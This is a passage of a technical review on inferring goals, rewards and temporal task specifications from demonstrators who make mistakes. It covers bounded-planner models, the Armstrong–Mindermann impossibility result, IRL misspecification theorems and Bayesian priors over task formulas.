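A demonstrator can know every fact about its environment and still fail to plan far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) study this in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, using a maze in which an agent wants one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. An agent that uses its key on the first door it meets may then be unable to reach the gem it wants.

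Their modelled agent searches for a plan until it has examined a random number of states, called its *search budget*. After each state it continues with probability *q* and otherwise gives up, and the search ends once it has given up *r* times. With their usual settings of *q* = 0.95 and *r* = 2, the average budget is 38 states. The agent favours states with a low value of *f*, which is the cost of reaching the state plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. It chooses a state with probability proportional to exp(−*f*/*γ*), where *γ* sets how noisy the search is. When the budget runs out, the agent carries out its partial plan and then plans again from the state it has reached.

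The observer can't sum over every possible plan, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sample hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. As observations arrive, the algorithm gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted them, and it occasionally replaces the least probable ones. It extends a hypothetical plan only when the demonstrator reaches the end of it, so the observer doesn't have to work out the best policy for every goal in advance. In the maze, inference took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for ordinary Bayesian IRL, which never did better than chance.

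In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal at several points in ten trajectories, six of which were inefficient or failed. The bounded-planner model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the people's average judgements. The correlation for Bayesian IRL was 0.51, even in a version that used the observed trajectories in advance to focus its computation. The bounded-planner model was better at early inference, ranking the true goal first in 74% of cases after the first quarter of a trajectory, against 44% for that version of Bayesian IRL. Three quarters of the way through, Bayesian IRL led by 80% to 74%. The inefficient trajectories in this comparison were generated by the same planning model that the bounded-planner model assumes, which favours it. On trajectories from five people, it still ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a task with lettered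 blocks.

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) added two more kinds of mistake to this planner. At each step, the agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, or correct an earlier confusion. It may also take an unintended action, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. In one block-stacking example, the agent means to spell "pear" but stacks "paer". People recognised the intended word once all four letters were in the tower. A model with only random action errors gave more probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

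In a similar case from the maze experiment, the agent used up its key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and could never open the second. People concluded at that moment that it wanted the red gem, but the random-error model shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

Over 16 trajectories in each experiment, the full model's correlation with human judgements was 0.87 in the maze (18 participants) and 0.86 with the blocks (27 participants), higher than for any simpler model. However, models without short planning did slightly better on unintended actions in the maze, and other models did slightly better with the blocks on both short planning and unintended actions. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that random error could account for the planning mistakes with the blocks, because these took only one or two moves to undo. They chose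 each model's settings to maximise its agreement with people, so these correlations measure how well a model matches human judgements, not how often it finds the right goal.

Two of their smaller findings bear on how much detail an observer needs. When they removed either goal confusion or short planning from the model for the blocks, the best-fitting rate of unintended actions rose from 5% to 20%, because the model counted errors it could no longer represent as unintended actions. Participants who watched an unintended action correctly identified the kind of mistake only 20% of the time, even though people were generally good at inferring the goal. An observer may therefore be able to infer the task without determining what went wrong, by summing over the possible causes.

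### Foresight that changes from moment to moment

People don't always look equally far ahead. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let planning depth depend on the situation. They learn a single reward function and several policies that share it, each of which adds up the reward over a different number of steps and relies on a learned estimate for everything later. A second network, the *router*, then gives each depth a weight that depends on the current state. The predicted probability of an action is

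*π*(*a* | *s*) = Σ P(*d* | *s*) × *π*_d(*a* | *s*)

where *π*_d is the policy for depth *d*.

The method was tested on recordings of people in two simulated traffic tasks, crossing a road on foot and overtaking on a highway. On held-out episodes, it correctly predicted 64.7% of actions for the 52 pedestrians and 71.8% for the 47 drivers. A standard IRL method that assumes unlimited foresight predicted 54.9% and 62.9%, respectively. Measures derived from the inferred depth also correlated with how anxious or impulsive participants said they were.

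This is good evidence that modelling variable foresight helps predict behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it helps infer what people want. The method learned a reward consistent with the one from standard IRL, so the improvement came mainly from the model of planning. The weights on the different planning depths are also only a proxy for how far ahead someone was looking, since Kim and colleagues chose them to maximise the probability of the recorded actions.

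Some mistakes fade with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator that is still learning to act well for its own reward. In one model, the demonstrator has no regret in the long run, meaning that on average it eventually does about as well as the best fixed strategy. In the other, it gradually approaches the exponential choice rule. The paper proves guarantees for inferring the reward in some of these settings and proves that no guarantee is possible in others.

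### Letting a language model choose the causes

In all these models, a researcher decided beforehand which mistakes to allow. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) leaves this decision to a language model. The system reads a description of someone's behaviour and a question about that person's mind, such as what they want or believe. It starts with the simplest model of the person that could answer the question and considers only the latest time step. The language model proposes possible values for each unknown and estimates the conditional probabilities, and the system combines these using Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds another unknown, such as a belief, or considers an earlier time step.

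The score that guides these additions is

utility = −(entropy of the answer) − *α* × (number of mental variables)

where *α* is the price of an extra variable. In a question about whether a character believes that some roses are fresh, the first model gave a probability of 50%, which has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The system therefore had to extend the model, and the final version included what the character could observe, believed and wanted.

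AutoToM answered 82.4% of the questions correctly across five benchmarks. An earlier version, which used the 2024 language model GPT-4o, scored 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. The earlier version scored 82.7% when people specified the agent models by hand, so choosing the variables automatically lowered its accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points on these tests.

More confident models score higher, however, and patterned mistakes can make a bad model very confident. In the corridor example, the model without beliefs favours the wrong task by 900 billion to 1, so its entropy is practically zero. Including the belief raises the entropy to 0.64 nats and adds a variable, both of which lower the score. A system that started with the simpler model would accept it without considering the false belief. AutoToM would avoid this only if the language model included beliefs from the start,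 and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system sometimes fails to recognise a relevant variable.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a smaller role. The language model writes the rules of the environment and lists the possible goals, beliefs, rewards and costs, and a planning algorithm then calculates how probable each action is. This method matched human judgements more closely than a version in which the language model drew the final conclusions. It also seems safer for inferring tasks from demonstrations, because an observer can check written rules more easily than hundreds of estimated probabilities.

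### Goals, rewards and specifications

| Work | What the observer infers | Mistakes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Rewards, beliefs and discounting | False belief, temptation, random error |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | A goal from a short list | Short and noisy planning |
| Alanqary and colleagues | A goal from a short list | Confused goals, short planning, unintended actions |
| Gelpí and colleagues | A preference ranking | Ignorance |
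| Zhang and colleagues | Whatever the question asks for, such as a goal or belief | False belief |
| Ying and colleagues | Goals, beliefs, rewards or costs | False belief, random error |
| Kim and colleagues | A reward function | Planning depth that varies |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | A reward function | Mistakes made while learning |

None of these works infers a rule about the order of events, such as the drying rule. A goal like "hold the red gem" is a very simple specification, and the longest list of goals in the experiments by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had 20 entries.

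The extension is easy to write down, since the joint posterior already includes *φ*, but it is hard to apply because a specification gives a reward only at the end. A demonstrator that looks three steps ahead and is six steps from the nearest yellow tile finds a value of zero everywhere, so a model that ignored everything beyond those three steps would predict random moves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by giving their agent a rough estimate of the distance to the goal, which guides it even when the goal lies beyond its plan. In the running example, someone would have to supply such an estimate for every candidate task. "Distance to yellow" would produce a demonstrator that tends to forget to dry off, whereas "distance to brown if wet, otherwise to yellow" would produce one that remembers. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated block-stacking behaviour with a cruder estimate than the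 observer assumed, the share of cases in which the true word ranked first fell from 87% to 43%, though they attribute part of the drop to the behaviour being more random.

### What each extra explanation costs

Each cause of error that the observer allows for is another way to explain the demonstrator's behavior as a mistake. In the corridor example, allowing for one false belief gave the plain task a probability of 66%. Suppose the observer also allows for a habit of always turning left, which would produce the same detour and also has a prior of 10%. The probability of the plain task then rises to 78%, and a third such cause would raise it to 84%. With enough of these causes, it would return to its prior of 95%, and the observer would have learned nothing about the task from the ten detours.

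Bayes' rule does penalise explanations that spread their probability over many possible mistakes. If the 10% for a false belief has to cover ten different corridors, only 1% is left for this one, and the probability of the plain task falls to 16%. The comparison is fair only if the observer has also divided the prior for extra rules among all the rules that the demonstrator might have been following. The same effect appears in the donut example, where the naive agent turns in at the far shop only if the cafe is worth between 17.5 and 20. Evans and colleagues say that, without other evidence, their model rated false beliefs as more likely than temptation because temptation explained the routes only for a narrow range of utilities. But the penalty depends on the priors, and nobody has a good estimate of how often demonstrators misjudge corridors.

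Modeling the extra causes also takes more computing time. Scoring every candidate under ten beliefs and four planning depths would multiply the number of policies by 40, which would lengthen the six- and nine-minute searches in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* to roughly four and six hours. Sampling plans, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do, would reduce this time but make the posterior approximate.

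It therefore makes sense to add a cause only when there is separate evidence for it. For example, the observer could ask the demonstrator to recharge and nothing else. If it still takes the long route, the brown rule can't be the reason, and the observer can raise the prior for a false belief or a habit before returning to the unknown task. This assumes that the demonstrator understood the request and that its beliefs stay the same across tasks. Kim and colleagues note that without some assumption of this kind, many combinations of reward and planning process can produce the same behaviour.

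## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Every likelihood so far has rested on an assumption about how the demonstrator turns a task into behaviour: that it makes random errors, allows for the wind, or holds one of a few false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't infer both the task and how the demonstrator turns it into behaviour from behaviour alone, however much of it the observer sees.

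They describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner covers everything else that shapes the agent's behaviour, including its foresight, biases and false beliefs. A pair (*p*, *R*) is *compatible* with a policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*. They assume that the observer already knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, so more observation would add nothing.

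For every reward function, some planner produces the observed policy *π*, because a planner can output *π* whatever the reward. An observer who allows every possible planner therefore can't rule out any reward function.

### Five explanations for one policy

We can shrink the running example to two states. The demonstrator stands between a yellow tile and a brown one, and is either dry or wet. When it is dry, it steps onto yellow, which ends the episode. When it is wet, it steps onto brown, which dries it. Each row of this table pairs a planner with rewards for the four possible moves, and every row produces exactly this behaviour. (The planners that look ahead discount later rewards slightly.)

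| Planner | Dry, to yellow | Dry, to brown | Wet, to yellow | Wet, to brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead and maximises total reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: maximises immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: minimises immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Looks ahead and minimises total reward | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Most people would choose the first row. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy rows degenerate pairs, and anyone can construct them for any policy. The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does. The anti-greedy pair negates both the planner and the reward of the greedy pair, and the last row does the same to the first.

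The choice of row matters once someone acts on the inferred reward. A robot maximising the first row's reward would dry off and then recharge. With the second row it would have no reason to do anything, with the third it would value drying off as highly as recharging, and with either of the last two rows it would avoid recharging while dry.

Observing the demonstrator in more environments can resolve some of the ambiguity in ordinary IRL, but the results that show this assume that the demonstrator acts optimally or by some other known rule. Without such an assumption, more environments don't help, because an indifferent planner can fit the behaviour in each new one as well.

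### Half of the worst possible loss

The *regret* of a policy is the expected reward it gives up by not being the best one:

Reg(*π*, *R*) = *V*\*(*R*) − *V*(*π*, *R*)

Here *V*(*π*, *R*) is the policy's expected total reward and *V*\*(*R*) is the highest that any policy can achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards. Whatever policy *π* the observer adopts on the demonstrator's behalf,

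max over *R* of Reg(*π*, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over *π*′ and *R* of Reg(*π*′, *R*)

To see why, take the reward function *R* with the largest gap in value between its best and worst policies, and call that gap *G*. If the true reward is *R*, the regret of *π* is the best policy's value minus *π*'s value. If the true reward is −*R*, the regret is *π*'s value under *R* minus the worst policy's value under *R*. These regrets add up to *G*, so at least one of them is *G*/2 or more.

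Suppose the observer must choose once between two actions, each worth between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other method guarantees less. Someone who had never seen the demonstrator could also toss a coin, so watching the demonstrator has not improved the guarantee.

Lazzati and Metelli define the *uninformativeness* of the data for a given purpose as the worst-case loss that remains after the most cautious choice. This loss can be small in their framework because the data come with an assumption about the expert, for instance that its policy is within a known margin of the best. Without any such assumption, all rewards remain possible, and the demonstrations are no more informative than no data.

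### Why simplicity doesn't help

The usual remedy for a result like this is a prior that favours simple explanations. Bayes' rule also seems to penalise the indifferent planner, since such a planner could have produced any behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. In the corresponding prior, each extra bit of program halves the probability. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward yields the policy, so a program for the pair is nearly a program for the policy and can't be much shorter than the shortest one. A few extra instructions also turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. In the greedy pair, for example, the reward is 1 if the action is the one the policy would take and 0 otherwise, and the planner takes the action with the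 highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the shortest possible length. Their programs have to specify this particular policy, but so does the program for any other compatible pair.

An even simpler change is to reverse both the reward and the planner's response to it. If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same policy as *p* applied to *R*. The two pairs differ by little more than two minus signs, so choosing the simpler pair does not reliably distinguish a reward from its opposite.

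Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. If the measure also counts running time, the indifferent planner does as well as before, and so do the other two degenerate planners if they can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair. A rule that the planner and the reward must be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but other degenerate pairs could satisfy it by splitting the complexity between the planner and the reward.

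### Which parts are proved

The results about degenerate and reversed pairs are formal once we fix a "reasonable" description language, meaning one in which the operations above add at most *c* bits. The argument needs a condition like this because anyone can design a language that gives the true pair the code 0 and all other pairs very long codes. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

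The constant *c* also matters more than it may seem. If the two minus signs add ten bits to the description, the prior favours the unreversed pair by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, which is large by the standards of most priors. But the argument gives no reason to expect the prior to favour the true pair. A language with minimisation as its basic operation would favour the reversed pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, rather than tied with them. Their evidence comes from psychology. The last digits of people's social security numbers influence how much they will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the sizes of many such effects. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian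 participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in a well-known puzzle about gambles changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair would therefore have to contain information about the person judging as well as the person being judged.

This is plausible for people but much less so for a simulated robot. The shortest program for a gridworld agent's behaviour may well be its actual planning algorithm applied to its actual task. The true pair would then be among the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would only tie with it, but the observer still could not tell which pair is the true one.

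### Beating chance as a normative assumption

The argument carries over to specifications with little change. The planner becomes a map from a task to a policy. The indifferent planner is paired with the task "anything counts as success". The reward for whatever the demonstrator does becomes the set of traces in which the demonstrator always follows its observed policy. Negating both the planner and the task in this last pair gives a demonstrator that tries to fail at the task of departing from that policy.

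Limiting the candidates to short formulas would probably exclude the last two tasks. But even if only "recharge" and "recharge, but not while wet" remained, an observer who allowed every planner couldn't choose between them, because an indifferent planner is compatible with both.

Specification inference gets its answers by restricting the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that nobody can deduce from observations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues adopted one of these, the rule that a demonstrator satisfies its task at least as often as random actions would. In the causal model, this means the rationality coefficient can't be negative. Without the rule, a task and its negation would explain the same behaviour equally well, with coefficients of opposite sign. The rule excludes all such reversed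 explanations, and it is reasonable because hardly anyone demonstrates a task by trying to fail at it.

However, the rule admits the task "exactly these traces", and it can't determine whether the demonstrator who avoided the open corridor wanted to visit the brown tile or thought the door was locked. It can also exclude the true task, as it does for the demonstrator that recharges while wet, believing that a white tile has dried it. That demonstrator may move exactly like one that intends to recharge while wet, so the observer might never discover the error, however long it watched.

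### How accurate does the error model have to be?

An observer who has to assume something about the planner would want a nearly correct assumption to give a nearly correct answer. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors an observer can tolerate in the three standard assumptions about demonstrators, given unlimited data and a known environment.

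| Assumed demonstrator | Real demonstrators for which the inferred reward has the right best policies | Real demonstrators for which it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Only those that fit the assumption | None, even if the assumption is true |
| Follows the exponential rule | Any that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Those with a different rationality coefficient |
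| Maximises causal entropy | No simple description | Those with a different rationality coefficient |

The exponential rule does surprisingly well even if the demonstrator makes serious mistakes as often as minor ones, as long as the best action is the most frequent one in every state. A patterned mistake breaks this condition, since the demonstrator who wrongly believes the door is locked takes the worse route every time.

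None of the three assumptions is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance between rewards that is 0 when they rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. Almost any two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. They prove that, however small the error, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one. In 2022, they had presumed that small errors would lead to similar rewards.

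Suppose, for example, that the true discount factor is 0.990 and the observer assumes 0.991. Take any reward function that fits the behaviour, then add 991 for stepping onto a certain lava tile and subtract 1,000 for stepping off it. Under the assumed discount factor, the two changes cancel because 0.991 × 1,000 = 991, so the new reward function fits just as well. Under the true discount factor, they add a bonus of 991 − 990 = 1 for every brief visit to the lava. With a smaller error, larger numbers would have the same effect.

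A similar trick works with the transition probabilities. Suppose the observer thinks a move slips with probability 1/32. Subtracting 1 from the reward for arriving safely and adding 31 to the reward for slipping leaves the move's average reward unchanged. If the true probability is 1/16, the same changes raise its average reward by 1.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. With a rationality coefficient of 1, a demonstrator recharges 50.25% of the time if recharging is worth 0.01 more to it than not recharging, and 49.75% of the time if recharging is worth 0.01 less. An error of half a percentage point in estimating the policy is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this weakness, as long as the class of possible rewards is broad enough.

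These are all worst cases, in which one contrived reward is enough to defeat a guarantee. The lava example would not be a problem under a prior that made rewards in the thousands improbable, and a demonstrator that succeeds nine times in ten is usually not choosing almost at random. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the results, as long as the true reward is still among those allowed.

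A specification is a restriction of this kind. It assigns 1 or 0 to a whole trace, so it can't express a bonus of 991 followed by a penalty of 1,000. If every episode has the same length, the discount factor scales the value of every success equally and can't change which behaviour is best. The restriction doesn't help with mistakes about the dynamics, such as that of the observer who overlooked the wind beside the lava.

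Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) analysed the same question earlier, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the error by the ordinary distance between the numbers in two reward functions. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be tiny for two rewards with opposite aims, if both consist of small numbers. They also criticise the assumption that a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. Their last objection is that many of the results rely on strong log-concavity, roughly that the likelihood has one sharply curved peak. Hong and colleagues didn't establish whether that condition normally holds.

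### A perfect fit proves little

A wrong error model can still fit the demonstrator's behaviour well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from a reward that fits any policy in which every action has some probability. The reward for an action is the logarithm of that probability, ln *π*(*a* | *s*). If a wet demonstrator dries off 90% of the time and recharges 10% of the time, the rewards are ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30. Their exponentials, 0.9 and 0.1, add up to 1. The same holds in every state, so the log-sum-exp is always zero and the future doesn't affect the choice. This is a probabilistic form of the earlier greedy pair.

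To choose among the rewards that fit equally well, the method adds a *normalisation*, such as a rule that doing nothing is always worth zero. If the demonstrator doesn't follow the assumed exponential model, the method still returns a single reward, but it may not be the demonstrator's. Rawat and Rust similarly warn that a wrong normalisation can fit the observed behaviour perfectly while producing wrong rewards and wrong predictions about new environments. They also describe *rational expectations*, which economists use to identify rewards, as a strong assumption. It holds that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which would rule out the demonstrator's false belief about the corridor from the start.

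Some questions can be answered even when behaviour does not determine the reward. The 2025 paper proves that the logarithmic reward correctly gives the difference in value between any two policies, provided that the behavioural model is right and the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. Rawat and Rust cite work from 2021 and 2026 showing that certain predictions about changed environments are also safe. An observer who needs only one of these answers does not have to resolve the remaining ambiguity, but all of these results assume that the planner is known.

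### Where the missing assumptions could come from

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an observer who has even more than a complete policy. The observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

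Christiano explains that accuracy, the normal standard for a model, is the wrong one here, because a perfectly accurate model of a person also reproduces the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, a machine has to discard parts of the behaviour, and only a model of mistakes can determine which parts. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair". More data would improve the predictions without showing which of the predicted actions are mistakes.

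He makes an exception for narrow domains in which people act almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He counts driving from one place to another as such a domain, but not designing a city. Most of the experiments on specification inference clearly fall under the exception. In a gridworld with a handful of colours, it is sensible to assume a planner and proceed with the inference. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument does not count against doing so, but it is a reason not to treat success there as evidence that the same assumptions will work for complicated human tasks.

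The observer can also try to learn the planner from tasks whose goals are already known. Skalse and Abate cite Shah and colleagues (2019) as an example of learning the behavioural model from data. A later version of the paper by Armstrong and Mindermann describes a method that starts with a flexible planner set to noisy rationality and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. They call it a promising first try, but note that it assumes that the true planner is close to noisy rationality and that the learner can train on examples of planning.

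Observing a demonstrator on known tasks rules out some explanations of its behaviour. If it behaves differently when we ask it to recharge and when we ask it to dry off, it isn't indifferent, and if it usually succeeds, it isn't trying to fail. But a planner that handles those two tasks normally and ignores all others would fit the same behaviour equally well. With two known tasks, as with one, the observer has to assume that the causes of mistakes carry over to other tasks. This seems reasonable for similar tasks and is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality.

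Another proposal would give the observer a principled prior over planners by treating apparent irrationality as the best use of limited computing power, or as behaviour that would have been rational in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is extremely difficult in practice, and they reject its premise that human goals are roughly those of evolution. Christiano also worries that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which isn't what the observer wants to infer.

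People's shared judgements look more promising. We often agree that someone has made a mistake, although the impossibility result applies to us as much as to a machine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. An observer could use those priors, for instance by asking people which of a demonstrator's actions were errors. The experiments with mazes and lettered blocks suggest that this would work for simple goals, where people's judgements were consistent enough for a model to match. For more contested choices, the cultural differences that make reasonable planners so complex would also make the judgements unreliable.

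Finally, the observer can look at more than behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. These two rewards are opposites, but they lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. Even then, we would have to know that a variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability, and the variables in a human brain aren't labelled.

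## Setting the candidates and their prior probabilities

An observer with a model of the demonstrator's errors still has to decide which tasks to consider and how probable each one is before seeing the demonstrations. A narrow class of candidates may leave out the true task, which then has a posterior probability of zero whatever the demonstrator does. A broad class is more likely to include the true task, but it also includes candidates that merely list the demonstrated traces, which fit the demonstrations perfectly but predict nothing about other situations.

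The class of all finite automata has no limit on the number of memory states. Even with five memory states and the four colours of the running example, there are 5²⁰ × 2⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁵, ways to fill in the transition table and choose the accepting states. The alternative is to write a template in advance and let the observer decide only how to fill it in.

### A template with three kinds of rule

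In 2018, Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, proposed such a template. It builds formulas from *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about the current state, such as "the fork is in place". Every formula joins clauses of three kinds by "and":

- G *τ*: the proposition *τ* always holds. A robot must never collide with anything, for example.
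- *π*₁ → F *ω*₁: if condition *π*₁ holds at the start, subtask 1 must eventually be complete. The dessert spoon has to go on the table only if the menu includes dessert.
- *π*₁ → (¬*ω*₂ U *ω*₁): if condition *π*₁ holds at the start, subtask 2 must not be complete until subtask 1 is.

Someone supplies the propositions and lists the possible constraints and subtasks. The observer then infers which constraints apply, which subtasks are required and which pairs of subtasks have a fixed order. For a table with eight pieces and one centrepiece to avoid, one version of the template allows about 200 million combinations, far fewer than the number of five-state automata.

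The drying rule from the running example doesn't fit the template. It takes effect when the demonstrator steps in water, but the template's conditions refer only to the start of the trace. The closest clause is "no yellow until brown", which would needlessly require a dry demonstrator to visit a brown tile and would accept one that visits brown, then blue, then yellow. Someone could add the proposition "not recharging while wet" and require it to hold always, but they would again have to guess half of the rule in advance.

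### Three priors over orderings

The prior includes each possible constraint and each possible subtask independently with probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues offer three priors for the orderings, each a short random procedure for generating an ordering.

The *single chain* prior shuffles the subtasks and requires them to be completed in exactly the resulting order. With five subtasks, each of the 120 possible orders is equally likely.

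The *set of chains* prior also shuffles the subtasks, but then splits the sequence into chains by cutting between neighboring subtasks, each time with probability 0.3. The order matters within a chain but not between chains. Five subtasks have four places for a cut, so they form a single chain with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%, and have no fixed order with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%.

The *forest* prior adds the subtasks one at a time to a collection of trees. Each new subtask either starts its own tree, with a weight of 5, or joins an existing tree, with a weight equal to the number of subtasks already in it. A subtask must come before everything below it in its tree, but separate branches can happen in any order. A forest can therefore require the large plate before both the fork and the bowl without fixing which of those two comes first. Because each subtask has at most one parent, the prior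 can't express a task where the bowl must come after both the plate and the fork but those two can come in either order.

### Two likelihoods

The simpler of the two likelihoods gives a demonstration a probability of 1 − *ε* if it satisfies the formula and *ε* if it doesn't, whatever the formula is. The other favours formulas that are harder to satisfy by chance. A formula with *N* clauses has 2ᴺ combinations of true and false clauses, and only one makes them all true. If all combinations were equally likely, random behaviour would satisfy the formula with probability 1/2ᴺ, so each demonstration that satisfies the formula gives that formula a weight of 2ᴺ.

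Suppose a demonstration satisfies two formulas, one with five clauses and one with three. It multiplies the odds in favor of the five-clause formula by 2⁵/2³ = 4. Five such demonstrations multiply those odds by 4⁵ = 1,024.

One violation is meant to cancel four satisfactions. If a sixth demonstration breaks the five-clause formula but satisfies the three-clause one, the five-clause formula loses 20 of its 25 doublings and keeps 5. The three-clause formula then has 18 doublings, so it leads by a factor of 2¹³, or about 8,000 to 1.

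The published value of *ε* is harder to interpret. It is 4 × ln 2 × the largest number of clauses the template allows. For the table with eight pieces, that number is 37, so *ε* is about 103 and can't be a probability. It makes sense as a logarithm, in which case a violation subtracts as much as four satisfactions of the longest possible formula would add.

The choice of likelihood matters even when the demonstrations contain no mistakes. Suppose the true task has five constraints and four required subtasks, and every demonstration satisfies all nine clauses. Under the simpler likelihood, omitting a true clause never lowers a candidate's likelihood, so each clause keeps its prior probability of 0.8. The probability that all nine belong to the task is then 0.8⁹, or 13%, however many demonstrations the observer sees. Under the other likelihood, the odds for each clause start at 4 to 1 and double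 with every demonstration. After five demonstrations the odds are 128 to 1, and the probability that all nine clauses belong to the task is 93%.

The factor of two comes from the size principle, which favours the smallest set that fits the examples. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, tested it on eight people, who saw numbers that fit a hidden rule and judged which others would fit. After seeing only 16, they gave fairly similar ratings to most numbers. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected almost everything else, although "even numbers" also fits those examples. A Bayesian model with the size principle explained 91% of the variance in their judgements, compared with 74% for a version that ignored size. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, found broad support for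 the principle across diverse datasets.

These studies show how people generalise, but the principle is justified as a likelihood only if the examples are drawn at random from the true set, and demonstrators don't pick at random from all the successful traces. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, found in simulations that a learner given only demonstrations could become confident in a belief that matched the true task poorly. They suggest that identical demonstrations may have made an overly strict formula look more and more probable.

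Counting clauses is also a crude way to estimate how demanding a formula is. A rule that wrists must stay clear of a centrepiece gets the same factor of two as a rule that a bowl must go in exactly the right place, although most people would follow the first rule anyway. Orderings cause a further problem because their clauses overlap. A chain of five subtasks has ten ordered pairs, so it gets a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 per demonstration. A random order would match the chain once in 120 times, so the factor should be only 120. For eight subtasks, the factor is about 6,700 times too large.

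*Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) relates the clause count to the maximum entropy score, which compares the demonstrated success rate with chance. The two agree if the demonstrator almost always succeeds and each clause would hold by chance with probability one half, independently of the others. The clause count doesn't require a model of the environment's dynamics, but for the same reason it can't count a good attempt that failed as evidence for the task, a weakness it shares with the maximum entropy score.

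### Waypoints, a dinner table and an air battle

Shah and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that visited waypoints and avoided threats. They measured success by similarity, which is the number of clauses that the inferred and true formulas share divided by the number that appear in either. In the first scenario, the agent had to visit four waypoints in a fixed order and avoid five threats, whose positions changed with every demonstration. The size-based likelihood recovered the full specification better than the simpler likelihood, which left much of the probability on uninformative formulas.

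With only a few demonstrations, the forest prior recovered more of the correct orderings than the set-of-chains prior, but after 30 demonstrations only the set-of-chains prior had recovered the exact specification. In a second scenario, three of five waypoints had a fixed order, and the true formula was among the five most probable candidates under both priors with ten or more demonstrations. In a third scenario with no fixed order, the true formula was the most probable under both priors from ten demonstrations onwards, although the forest prior gave more probability to formulas with unnecessary orderings.

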